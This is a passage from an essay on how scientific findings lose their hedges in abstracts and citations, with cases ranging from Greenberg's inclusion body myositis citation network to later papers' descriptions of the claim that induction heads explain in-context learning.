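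Language models could well be part of the reason hedges have become less common. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. They also found that stock phrases such as "existing methods often" became about ten times as common. They argue that if researchers' norms had simply shifted, assertive words should have become more frequent as hedges disappeared. They think a loss of hedges without a rise in assertive words is what one would expect if models were editing the hedges out.

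But the same pattern, fewer hedges without more boosters, appeared in some fields long before ChatGPT. Yang and Guo (2025), in *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, compared 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020 in four fields, leaving out the abstracts. In physics, hedges fell from 11.8 to 7.1 per 1,000 words between 1960 and 2020, while boosters fell only from 9.0 to 8.4. The changes in mechanical engineering were almost the same.

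In 2023, Yao and colleagues found a similar decline after searching more than 2,600 research articles in *Science* for about 50 hedging terms. Use of these terms fell from 11.6 per 1,000 words in 1997 to 6.7 in 2021, according to the journal's news report as quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*. The blogger's title goes well beyond the study, which only counted words.

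These rates aren't directly comparable with those for machine learning, because each team used its own list of words and only Jang and colleagues looked at abstracts alone, but the speed of the decline is more informative. Hedging in *Science* fell by a little over 2 percent a year. Papers in Jang and colleagues' later group are on average about two and a half years newer than those in the earlier group, so at that pace hedging would have fallen by 5 or 6 percent. It fell by about four times as much. Something seems to have sped up the decline in machine learning, and language models are the obvious candidate.

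Language models probably don't explain the whole decline in hedging. If they had modified 22.5 percent of the abstracts and removed every hedge from them, the overall rate would have fallen by about 22.5 percent, which is roughly what happened. But models are unlikely to remove every hedge, so either many more researchers were using them than the estimate implies, which is quite possible by 2025, or something else changed as well. The field's topics shifted a good deal in these years, and Jang and colleagues didn't adjust for that. Hedging rates for each year would help, since a steady decline and a sudden fall after 2022 can produce the same difference between two averages.

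*SciZoom* itself is a small example of an abstract worded more confidently than the paper. In the results section, Jang and colleagues write that the loss of hedges "is consistent with" models removing caution. In the discussion, they add that the models would be doing this "rather than adding confidence". In the abstract, however, they say the findings suggest that "LLM-assisted writing produces more confident yet homogenized prose".

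### Does this carry over to interpretability?

The *SciZoom* collection includes 655 papers that list "interpretability" as a keyword. Jang and colleagues don't report a separate hedging rate for them, and many will be about non-mechanistic kinds of interpretability.

In a pilot study, the only direct comparison for mechanistic interpretability, Joshi and colleagues found a claim-method gap in 53.3 percent of claims from abstracts and 52.9 percent of claims from elsewhere in the papers. They conclude that strong causal wording is a habit of the field rather than a result of condensing a paper into an abstract.

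That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. It covers 135 claims from abstracts and only 51 from other sections, so a true difference of 15 percentage points in either direction would fit the data. The annotating model also recorded the wrong location for some claims, and mixing up abstract and body claims makes the two rates look more alike than they are.

More importantly, the pilot study would have missed the kind of change that Thelwall and Jang and colleagues looked for, because hedges don't affect a claim's rung. Researchers could drop "may" from every sentence of their abstracts without changing the result. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that many papers use strong language in the abstract and hedge in the body. They also compared different claims, so the study doesn't show what happens when researchers restate one claim in two places.

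The medical findings don't fully apply either. Reviewers can identify spin in a trial because the researchers name a primary outcome in advance, which anyone can compare with the abstract. Interpretability researchers don't usually choose one measure in advance, so they can more freely emphasize whatever worked, and reviewers have less to check the abstract against.

There is weak evidence that registering trials in advance reduces spin. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (2019), which covers acupuncture trials with non-significant results, spin appeared in the abstract conclusions of 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 never registered. With so few trials, that difference could easily be due to chance.

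Interpretability researchers probably leave some caveats out of their abstracts too. Some do keep the important ones, as Wang and colleagues did when they mentioned the remaining gaps in their account of GPT-2's circuit. To find out how typical that is, someone would have to compare how each paper words its main claim, hedges included, in the abstract and in the results and discussion. The 655 papers in Jang and colleagues' public collection would be a good place to start.

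## What happens to a finding when other papers cite it?

Authors who cite a finding usually have even less room for its caveats than an abstract allows, and many readers see only the shortened version.

In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar argued that a claim moves towards being a fact as later authors drop its "modalities", the words that tell readers who made the claim, on what grounds and how confidently. Dropping them turns "Smith's group has reported that X may release Y" into "X releases Y". Latour had spent two years observing a hormone laboratory, and the pair sorted scientists' statements into five types, which differ mainly in their modalities and range from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody writes them down. A claim moves back towards speculation if somebody restores the modalities, for instance by writing that Smith's group "claimed" it after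 testing an impure sample.

Authors often have good reason to drop hedges when they cite a finding. For example, it is well established that DNA has two strands, so they can say so without adding "may" or attributing the claim to Watson and Crick. But readers can't tell from the the wording of "X releases Y" whether twenty experiments have confirmed it or twenty authors have copied it from each other. Kathryn Horn raised this problem in *The Consequences of Citing Hedged Statements in Scientific Research Articles* (2001), pointing out that authors who paraphrase a past conclusion may change its hedges, which changes how uncertain the result appears even though nobody has collected new data.

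### How citations built a belief about a muscle disease

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) gives the fullest account of this process. Greenberg studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. According to the claim, patients' muscle fibers produce β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures the fibers. At least 200 articles had called this likely or established.

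He collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that had made a statement about the claim by October 2007. For each statement, he recorded the other papers cited in support. He then drew the literature as a network, with papers as points and citations as arrows. Of the 675 citations, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

The experimental evidence did not justify that imbalance. Greenberg compared ten papers with experimental data, and only four supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 and at most five in each of the others, in samples that typically contain thousands. Two more, from the same laboratory as the supportive papers,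 reported that the precursor of β-amyloid also appears in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so it may not be specific to this one.

Later papers cited the four supportive papers about 200 times and the six critical ones about 13 times, so 94 percent of these citations went to the supportive papers. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data. The laboratory's own members never cited one of their two critical papers, though they cited other experimental papers on β-amyloid 104 times.

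Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, meaning any chain of one or more citations that leads from one paper to another. If $p(X)$ is the number of paths that start at paper $X$, then

$$p(X) = \sum_{Y \text{ cited by } X} \left(1 + p(Y)\right)$$

If a new paper cites an experiment that cites nothing further, it adds one citation path. If it instead cites a review from which 30 paths already start, it adds 31, although the review contains no new evidence. Four reviews by one research group were on 95 percent of all the paths in the network, compared with 8 percent for four papers picked at random.

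Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, and supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. Paths multiply in any growing literature in which authors cite reviews, even when the central claim is true, so the second increase is less alarming than it sounds. The critical view had only 28 paths by 2007, which better indicates how hard it was to come across.

Greenberg's third distortion, invention, covers several ways of citing a paper for something that isn't in it:

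- In transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. One paper had suggested that deposits of β-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later author cited it for the flat statement that they appear before other damage.
- A dead-end citation leads to a paper with nothing on the subject. Of 37 citations supporting statements about this timing, nine led to papers that did not mention it.
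- In diversion, an author changes the meaning of the cited work. One paper had found no β-amyloid or precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Authors of three later papers cited it as confirmation, and those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.
- In back-door invention, authors present conference abstracts as full papers, so readers assume that reviewers have checked the methods. Greenberg counted 17 such citations.

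Greenberg altered the network on a computer to see how much the neglected papers mattered, making every supportive statement also cite the critical evidence available at the time. An algorithm like those that search engines use to rank web pages had originally identified ten papers as leading authorities, all favorable to the claim. After the change, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. Greenberg infers that belief would then have been evenly balanced, but the algorithm measures only where citations lead. Readers who knew both sets of papers might have found one set more convincing.

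The distortions also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. One applicant justified the proposed work by calling the accumulation "an early event in the disease". The applicant cited two papers for this, but it was a hypothesis in one and a likelihood in the other.

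Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. He suspects that it spread as an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, without adding new evidence. DisMech, a database of disease mechanisms, now lists the β-amyloid account as an overturned model in its *Inclusion Body Myositis* entry. The entry includes a warning that a hypothesis can keep more supporting than refuting citations simply because the supporting papers had decades to accumulate.

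### Other claims that spread through citation

Greenberg's 94 percent is probably an extreme figure. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, studied 36 articles on whether indoor pools cause childhood asthma. The articles had 570 opportunities to cite one another and did so 191 times. They cited 42 percent of the time when the earlier article supported a link with asthma and 32 percent when it rejected one, but this difference did not hold up in every analysis. Shared authorship mattered much more, as the odds of a citation were about five times as high when the two articles had an author in common.

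Selective citing was more obvious in research on surgery to remove tumors that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. In *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, Treasure (2014) describes what he and his colleagues found in the reference lists of 51 studies of the operation. The only study to compare patients with and without surgery, which questioned whether it helped, received two citations. A 1944 lecture on progress in chest surgery received 14, though it contains only one loosely relevant case report and its title wouldn't bring it up in a search. Treasure concludes that authors must have copied the reference from each other. He had publicly challenged the operation since 2007 and isn't a neutral judge of it, but anyone can check the reference lists.

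A finding can also lose its limits without being worded more confidently. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had searched the records of 11,882 hospital patients given narcotics and found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They concluded that addiction "is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction".

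*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 articles that had cited the letter by March 2017. Eleven other letters published in the same journal around the same time received a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2 percent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Doctors were by then prescribing opioids for chronic pain, and hospital patients' records provide little information about people who take the drugs for months at home.

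The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", contributed to the problem because it leaves out that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction. An author could repeat the title exactly and still overgeneralize the finding.

Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears. They can't establish this from a citation count, because they did not study prescribing. Citations of the letter rose sharply after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, was introduced in 1995. Its manufacturer pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about addiction. The company's marketing may have encouraged both the prescriptions and the citations.

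In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's approach to a much larger literature. Papers on food and water often open by stating that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 percent of freshwater withdrawals. The researchers traced these numbers through 3,693 documents dated 1966 to 2024.

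The researchers found that about 80 percent of the citation paths for the food figure, and 60 percent for the water figure, lead to no evidence. Half of these end in a document that gives the number without data or a source, and the other half end in one that doesn't contain the number. A further 11 percent lead to documents that the researchers couldn't obtain. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited for the numbers provide original data. The earliest original source for the 40 percent figure was a forecast of how much of the world's grain would have to come from irrigation by 2000. Only one later document in the network cites this forecast, so the popular number may have come from somewhere else.

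A poorly supported number can still be right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available data, they got a range of 18 to 50 percent for food and 45 to 90 percent for water. The range for water is wide, but 95 percent of the simulations for it fell between 70 and 85 percent, so the familiar figure of 70 percent seems to be at the low end of a fairly narrow range.

They also checked whether authors changed the strength of the claims they cited. In 9 percent of citation paths, an author had removed a qualifier from a figure, for example by shortening "approximately 70%" to "70%". In about 8 percent, an author had added one. Removing qualifiers was barely more common than adding them in this literature, although Latour and Woolgar's account might lead one to expect it to be much more common. However, "approximately" is a small qualifier to lose, and authors may treat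 a statistic differently from a hypothesis about a mechanism. The percentages also don't show how many authors altered a claim, because one early change is counted in every path that runs through it.

### How often do citing authors misstate a source?

Researchers who trace a single claim tend to choose one that already looks suspicious. To estimate how often ordinary citations are inaccurate, others check each citation in a sample of articles against its source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations, defined as any statements that an author attributes to a source. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) checks 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight leading psychology journals.

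| | Medicine (46 studies) | Psychology (89 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| All inaccurate citations | 16.9% | about 19% |
| Serious misrepresentation of the source | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Lesser faults | 7.8%, mostly factual slips | 9.3%, missing nuances |

The totals are similar, but the minor errors differ between the two fields. A typical one in medicine is to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which rarely changes the strength of a claim. Cobb and colleagues instead counted citations that left out important nuances of a result, which is much closer to dropping "in one small model" from an interpretability finding. The serious errors also include more than overstatement. In one medical example, authors made a claim about patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it.

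Error rates varied widely around the medical average, and a new study could plausibly find any rate from 5 to 46 percent. Baethge and Jergas think their average is more likely too low than too high. In 22 of the studies, the original researchers hadn't reported how many quotations they checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number. The error rate was 12.7 percent in those studies and 21.5 percent in the others. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s, when researchers began measuring the problem.

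Miscitation may have causes other than carelessness. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations*, a review of more than 1,400 papers, gives a much higher miscitation rate of 44.8 percent and explains it partly by ordinary features of memory. People tend to remember the gist of a paper but forget its details, confuse one source with another, and find a statement more believable after reading it several times. An author who read the original carefully can therefore still remember it as simpler than it was.

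Baethge and Jergas mention an earlier study in which 21 percent of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5 percent were negligible. But they found little firm evidence about the wider consequences of misquotation, and a paper can misquote a source and still reach a correct conclusion.

### Scoring 13 million citations

Checking citations by hand is slow, so Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens automated it in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025). They compared about 13 million pairs of sentences from many fields to measure citation fidelity, which is how closely a citing sentence matches the claim in the cited paper.

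The researchers started with about 42 million papers and looked for sentences that report a finding from a single source, with the reference at the end. A language model trained for the purpose picked out sentences that cite earlier work as background. A second model identified sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions. A third model, trained on pairs that people had rated, compared each citing sentence with each of those sentences and scored the pair from 1 (completely different findings) to 5 (exactly the same).

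An author rarely specifies which sentence of a paper a citation refers to, so Chen and colleagues used the highest score:

$$F(c, A) = \max_{s \in R(A)} \text{sim}(c, s)$$

Here $c$ is the citing sentence, $R(A)$ is the set of result and conclusion sentences in paper $A$, and $\text{sim}$ is the predicted similarity. Most citations scored around 3.5, between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same".

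This choice gives authors the benefit of the doubt, but the score can't detect an overstatement that began in the cited paper. Suppose the researchers who trained a probe wrote "layer 12 computes sentiment" in one sentence and described its limits in another. A later author who copied the strong sentence would get a nearly perfect score.

A low score isn't evidence of overstatement, because the score should also fall when a later author is more careful than the original researchers, for example by writing that an activation "may be associated with" the output when they wrote that it "drives" the output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes topic, generality and accuracy, and that it doesn't correspond directly to miscitation.

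Their own example of a faithful citation, which scored 4.147, turns an association into a possible cause, moving the claim up a rung on the causal ladder. The source reports that playing music and talking to a fetus "is associated with a broad reduction in autistic-like behaviors", and the citing authors write that it "might prevent traits of ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). In the low-fidelity example, which scored 2.817, both sentences concern limitations of a type of brain scan, but one is about variation within a person and the other about differences in equipment. The citation doesn't exaggerate the source, and the software may have matched the wrong sentence.

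The researchers then used a regression to see which features of a citation go with a higher score. Some of the estimates are:

| Feature | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| The cited paper is free to read | +0.024 |
| Both papers are in the same field | +0.029 |
| The two papers share an author | +0.017 |
| Each extra year between the papers | −0.007 |
| The citing paper is a review rather than a conference paper | +0.048 |
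| The citing paper is in computer science rather than biology | −0.206 |

Scores were also slightly lower when the first author was more senior or the cited paper was very popular. With 13 million pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and all the features together explain only about 5 percent of the variation. The large gap between biology and computer science may partly come from the method. The software that picks out results was trained on medical abstracts, so it could easily miss the relevant sentence in a computer science paper.

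### Citing through an intermediary

Researchers have long suspected that authors copy claims from other papers' citations. In psychology, *Telephone Games* (2026) traces the history of the inverse efficiency score, which combines people's speed and accuracy on a task. Most researchers who used the score relied on earlier users' judgment of it without checking the primary sources, and many credited it to the wrong source.

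Chen and colleagues tested whether such habits affect citations generally. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by year and field, that cited the same claim from the same original. In each pair, only one paper also cited an intermediary that had cited the original. The papers with an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low.

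The difference of 0.06 on a 1-to-5 scale is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, because most scores are close together (the standard deviation is roughly 0.26 in the full data). If the scores in the matched pairs vary as much, a randomly chosen paper without an intermediary would score higher than a randomly chosen paper with one about 56 percent of the time. This is a small effect, about as large as the difference associated with citing a paper that is eight or nine years older. The researchers measured only one step, so they don't know whether the losses add up along a longer chain.

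It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the intermediary. Authors who cite extra papers on a topic may be making a different kind of argument and be less interested in repeating the original claim closely. An intermediary and a later paper could both have low scores because their authors cared about the same side issue, even if neither copied the other. Chen and colleagues write in the body of the paper that intermediaries "may contribute" to low fidelity, but in the abstract they claim to "establish" the effect.

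Another problem could have made the effect look too small. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) describes authors who learn about a paper through an intermediary but cite only the original. Chen and colleagues would have counted these authors as having gone directly to the original. Their experiment modestly supports the idea that secondhand reading makes citations less faithful, but it provides no evidence that the citing sentences make stronger claims than the originals.

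### What should differ in interpretability?

Nobody has measured a comparable error rate for interpretability papers. Sentences that cite work on induction heads offer direct evidence about one well-known claim. Lin and Liu's audit contains serious errors in its descriptions of two of ten papers, which shows that specialists do misstate each other's work. But those errors made the original researchers seem less careful than they were, rather than giving their findings too much authority.

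It should help that most interpretability papers are free to read and that authors often cite work only a few years old. If Chen and colleagues' estimates apply, citing a free paper instead of a paywalled one adds 0.024 points, and citing a two-year-old paper instead of a ten-year-old one adds another 0.056. Together, these gains are slightly larger than the effect of an intermediary. But authors with free access may still read only the abstract.

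Short time lags also cause a problem that a fidelity score doesn't measure. When people build on a finding soon after it appears, other groups have had less time to test it, so an accurate citation may repeat a result that later fails. Preprints can also change after people cite them, as the abstract by Joshi and colleagues did, so an accurate citation of an older version may make a broader claim than the newer wording supports.

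Researchers should describe their own and close collaborators' work more accurately, since they know the limits of the experiments, but they may be worse at choosing which papers to cite. In the swimming literature, shared authorship was one of the strongest predictors of citation, and in Greenberg's network nearly all citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group. The same pattern could develop in a small field where a few laboratories train many of the researchers. Papers in that field would describe the work they cite accurately but rarely cite critical results from outsiders.

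Forum posts could make this problem better or worse. Interpretability researchers publish many results on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which don't require review before publication. An author who cites a post as if it were a reviewed paper does something close to Greenberg's back-door invention. But negative results are easier to publish on a forum than in a journal, and readers can post objections below the original claim. Those objections help only if later authors follow the link, and they are likely to be missing from any analysis that relies on a database of academic papers, such as Chen and colleagues'.

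Surveys are harder to judge. In Chen and colleagues' data, reviews represented their sources more closely than other papers did, so there is little reason to assume survey authors are especially careless. Yet reviews were the main channel of amplification in the β-amyloid literature. Both findings can hold, because a reviewer can describe every cited paper accurately and still leave out papers that disagree. Surveys in a fast-moving field may also go out of date within months while later authors still cite them instead of newer experiments. A few popular surveys could therefore influence the field's beliefs more than hundreds of ordinary citations. Comparing these surveys with the papers they cover, and with the critical papers they omit, would be a practical way to look for the distortions Greenberg found.

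## What happened to the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning?

Many papers say that language models learn from their prompts using small components called induction heads. The claim dates from 2022 and is useful to trace because the original researchers graded their own evidence and several teams have since tested it. In-context learning here means that a model gets better at prediction, or at a task, by using material in its prompt, without retraining.

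### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, whose layers usually combine attention heads with MLPs, components that process each position separately. Suppose a transformer has read "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs", with each word as one token. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley":

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The activations at "Dursley" now include the information that the token before was "Mrs".
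2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for a position that came right after an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and makes that token more likely to come next.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out the mechanism of induction heads from the weights of a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it (A B … A → B). This rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. A standard one-layer model can't follow it, because the induction head needs information that a head in an earlier layer has already moved.

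### What the 2022 paper claimed

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) asked whether induction heads also matter in much larger models. It hypothesized that these heads "might constitute the mechanism" for most in-context learning in large transformers. The abstract calls the evidence "preliminary and indirect".

They measured in-context learning by loss, which is high when a model has given the correct next token a low probability. Models usually predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, because they have more context to use. The researchers' score is the difference, written here so that higher is better:

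$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss at position $i$, and the loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The score was below 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

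Induction heads formed in the same short window. Olsson and colleagues saw this in models with two to 40 layers, but not in one-layer models. During the window, the models got better at predicting repeated names in the opening of *Harry Potter*. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect from induction heads, since "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test for a causal link, the researchers also changed the models' design. An attention head compares the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. They mixed each key $k_j$ with the one before it:

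$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\sigma(\alpha)$, a weight between 0 and 1. Each key can now carry information about the previous token, so a single layer can perform induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, each removing a single head. In the small models without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They did no ablations on the large models, where the experiments would have taken much more compute.

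For large models, they relied partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that could copy random sequences and also seemed to help translate between English, French and German. They also argued from continuity, since the large models' measurements looked much like the small models'. They summarized the evidence like this, using the strongest argument in each case:

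| Induction heads account for | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The well-known claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues gave reasons to doubt it. They had saved the large models only 14 or 15 times during training, so they couldn't tell precisely when induction heads formed or when in-context learning improved. Other kinds of heads that work in combination might also form around the same time, and in large models these could contribute more than induction heads do.

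"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is not entirely consistent in how strongly it states its claim. One heading introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", while the text below it calls the case "relatively strong, though not conclusive". But the abstract keeps the hedges and says that the evidence for larger models is correlational, so authors who read only the abstract could still have cited the paper accurately.

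### Two meanings for each term

Olsson and colleagues changed the definition of an induction head in 2022. In the 2021 work, it was the second head in the two-head mechanism described above. Reading such a mechanism from the weights of a large model with MLPs was too difficult, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token (copying).

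By this second definition, calling something an induction head describes its behavior, not how the model produces it. Olsson and colleagues themselves report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, one that uses information about positions. The test on random tokens also gives limited information about what a head does with ordinary text. The translation head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying.

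"In-context learning" also has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant that loss falls as the context gets longer. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, which Brown and colleagues made famous in their 2020 GPT-3 paper. A user gives a model a few examples of a task, and the model continues the pattern. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should produce "Cairo". A head that only copies can't do this, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

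Olsson and colleagues explained this difference and chose loss as the more general measure. They also suggested that induction heads in large models might match tokens that are similar but not identical, which could extend the finding to translation and other abstract tasks. But their evidence was a handful of examples, and they graded it as "plausibility".

An author who mixes these meanings can easily end up making the much stronger claim that large language models learn new tasks from examples through a simple two-head circuit. The circuit comes from a two-layer model, and the evidence for large models concerned loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* comes close to this popular version when it says earlier work "demonstrates" that learning new tasks from a prompt can be explained through circuits such as induction heads.

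### How fifteen later papers describe the finding

Most of the fifteen papers below came from full-text searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026, and the rest came from a search for later experiments. One search included the word "hypothesize" and another "showed", which will have affected the mix of wording. This is a convenience sample, so the counts don't estimate how common each kind of wording is.

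| How the paper treats the claim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Keeps the hedge, or the limit to small models | 5 |
| Drops the hedge or the limit | 4 |
| Keeps a hedge but changes the definition | 2 |
| Makes a narrower claim that doesn't need the hedge | 4 |

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) repeats the claim most faithfully. It says the 2022 paper gave "initial evidence" that induction heads "might be an underlying mechanism", and it includes that paper's definition of in-context learning in terms of loss. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) both use the word "hypothesized". Barez and colleagues limit the causal claim to the small model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and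 colleagues, 2025) says prior work "has argued" that induction heads are responsible for broader abilities, which at least presents the claim as an argument.

Four of the papers drop a hedge or qualification. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites six lines of evidence that induction heads "are a primary mechanism", where the original abstract had "may be the mechanistic source". *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing the heads "wipes out most in-context learning", but leaves out that this happened in small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) calls the mechanism "particularly important for in-context learning" without a hedge. Another survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), lists as a finding that these circuits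 "play a crucial role in implementing most ICL", but calls the same idea a hypothesis in the next sentence.

The two papers that change the definition are surveys, and both sound cautious. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) says that induction heads are "assumed critical" for in-context learning, but it cites the GPT-3 paper for the definition of in-context learning. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) says they are "believed to be critical" in a passage about solving specific tasks. It also describes an induction head as two attention heads working together in large language models, so it changes the meaning of both "in-context learning" and "induction head" while keeping a hedge.

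The last four papers make weaker claims. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) says only that induction heads are "helpful for copying words", and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) also mentions only copying. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) write in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* that the heads "are associated with improved later-token prediction". *Momentum Attention* (2026) reports that induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training. That is accurate, but the paper also calls the change "universal", and one-layer models don't show it.

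Another reader might code Feucht and colleagues, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* and *Momentum Attention* differently, so the number of papers that drop the hedge or the limit could range from three to six.

Of the five surveys in the sample, only the one by Barez and colleagues keeps both the limits and the definition intact. The papers that tested the claim tended to describe it more carefully, perhaps because researchers have to work out what a claim means before they can test it. With so few papers, the difference could be chance, but it fits the concern that surveys can spread a strengthened claim.

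An online summary of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, with the same title as the paper, contains both a confident and a hedged version of the claim. The pitch at the top says that the paper "provides strong evidence that these circuits are a primary mechanism". Much further down, the summary calls the evidence for large models "suggestive but not conclusive". Anyone who stops after the pitch will believe that the evidence is strong for transformers in general, although the researchers said so only for small ones.

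### What happened when researchers removed the heads

Crosbie and Shutova did the kind of experiment missing from the 2022 paper on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, but they measured few-shot accuracy instead of loss. They scored every head for prefix matching, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1 or 3 percent with that head's average output on unrelated text. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

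In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters (such as X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. In another, the labels depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on either task. Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples was as follows:

| Heads removed | Repeated letters | Word categories |
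|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% for prefix matching | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% for prefix matching | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 98.3% |

The effect on the letter task is striking because 1 percent of this model's heads is only about ten. The researchers also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy on the letter task still fell to 65.3 percent when they did this to 1 percent of heads, and to 58.7 percent with 3 percent. On ordinary language tasks, the models benefited little from the examples once the heads were removed.

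The "Foo" and "Bar" tasks are favorable tests for an induction head because the correct label is always in the prompt, and finding and copying it is enough. These results therefore support the popular version less strongly than they seemed to.

Yin and Steinhardt found another problem, which concerns a second kind of head. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find them, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's activation with its average from correct prompts:

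$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the head's average activation on correct prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ measures how strongly the model favors the right answer $y$. A head gets a high score if replacing its activation on the shuffled prompt with $\bar{a}$ helps the model recover the answer.

In seven of the 12 models studied, no head scored in the top 2 percent for both induction and function vectors. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads may therefore also remove heads that matter for another reason.

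To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects.

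They also repeated the experiment with the loss-based score. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the pattern reversed, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads.

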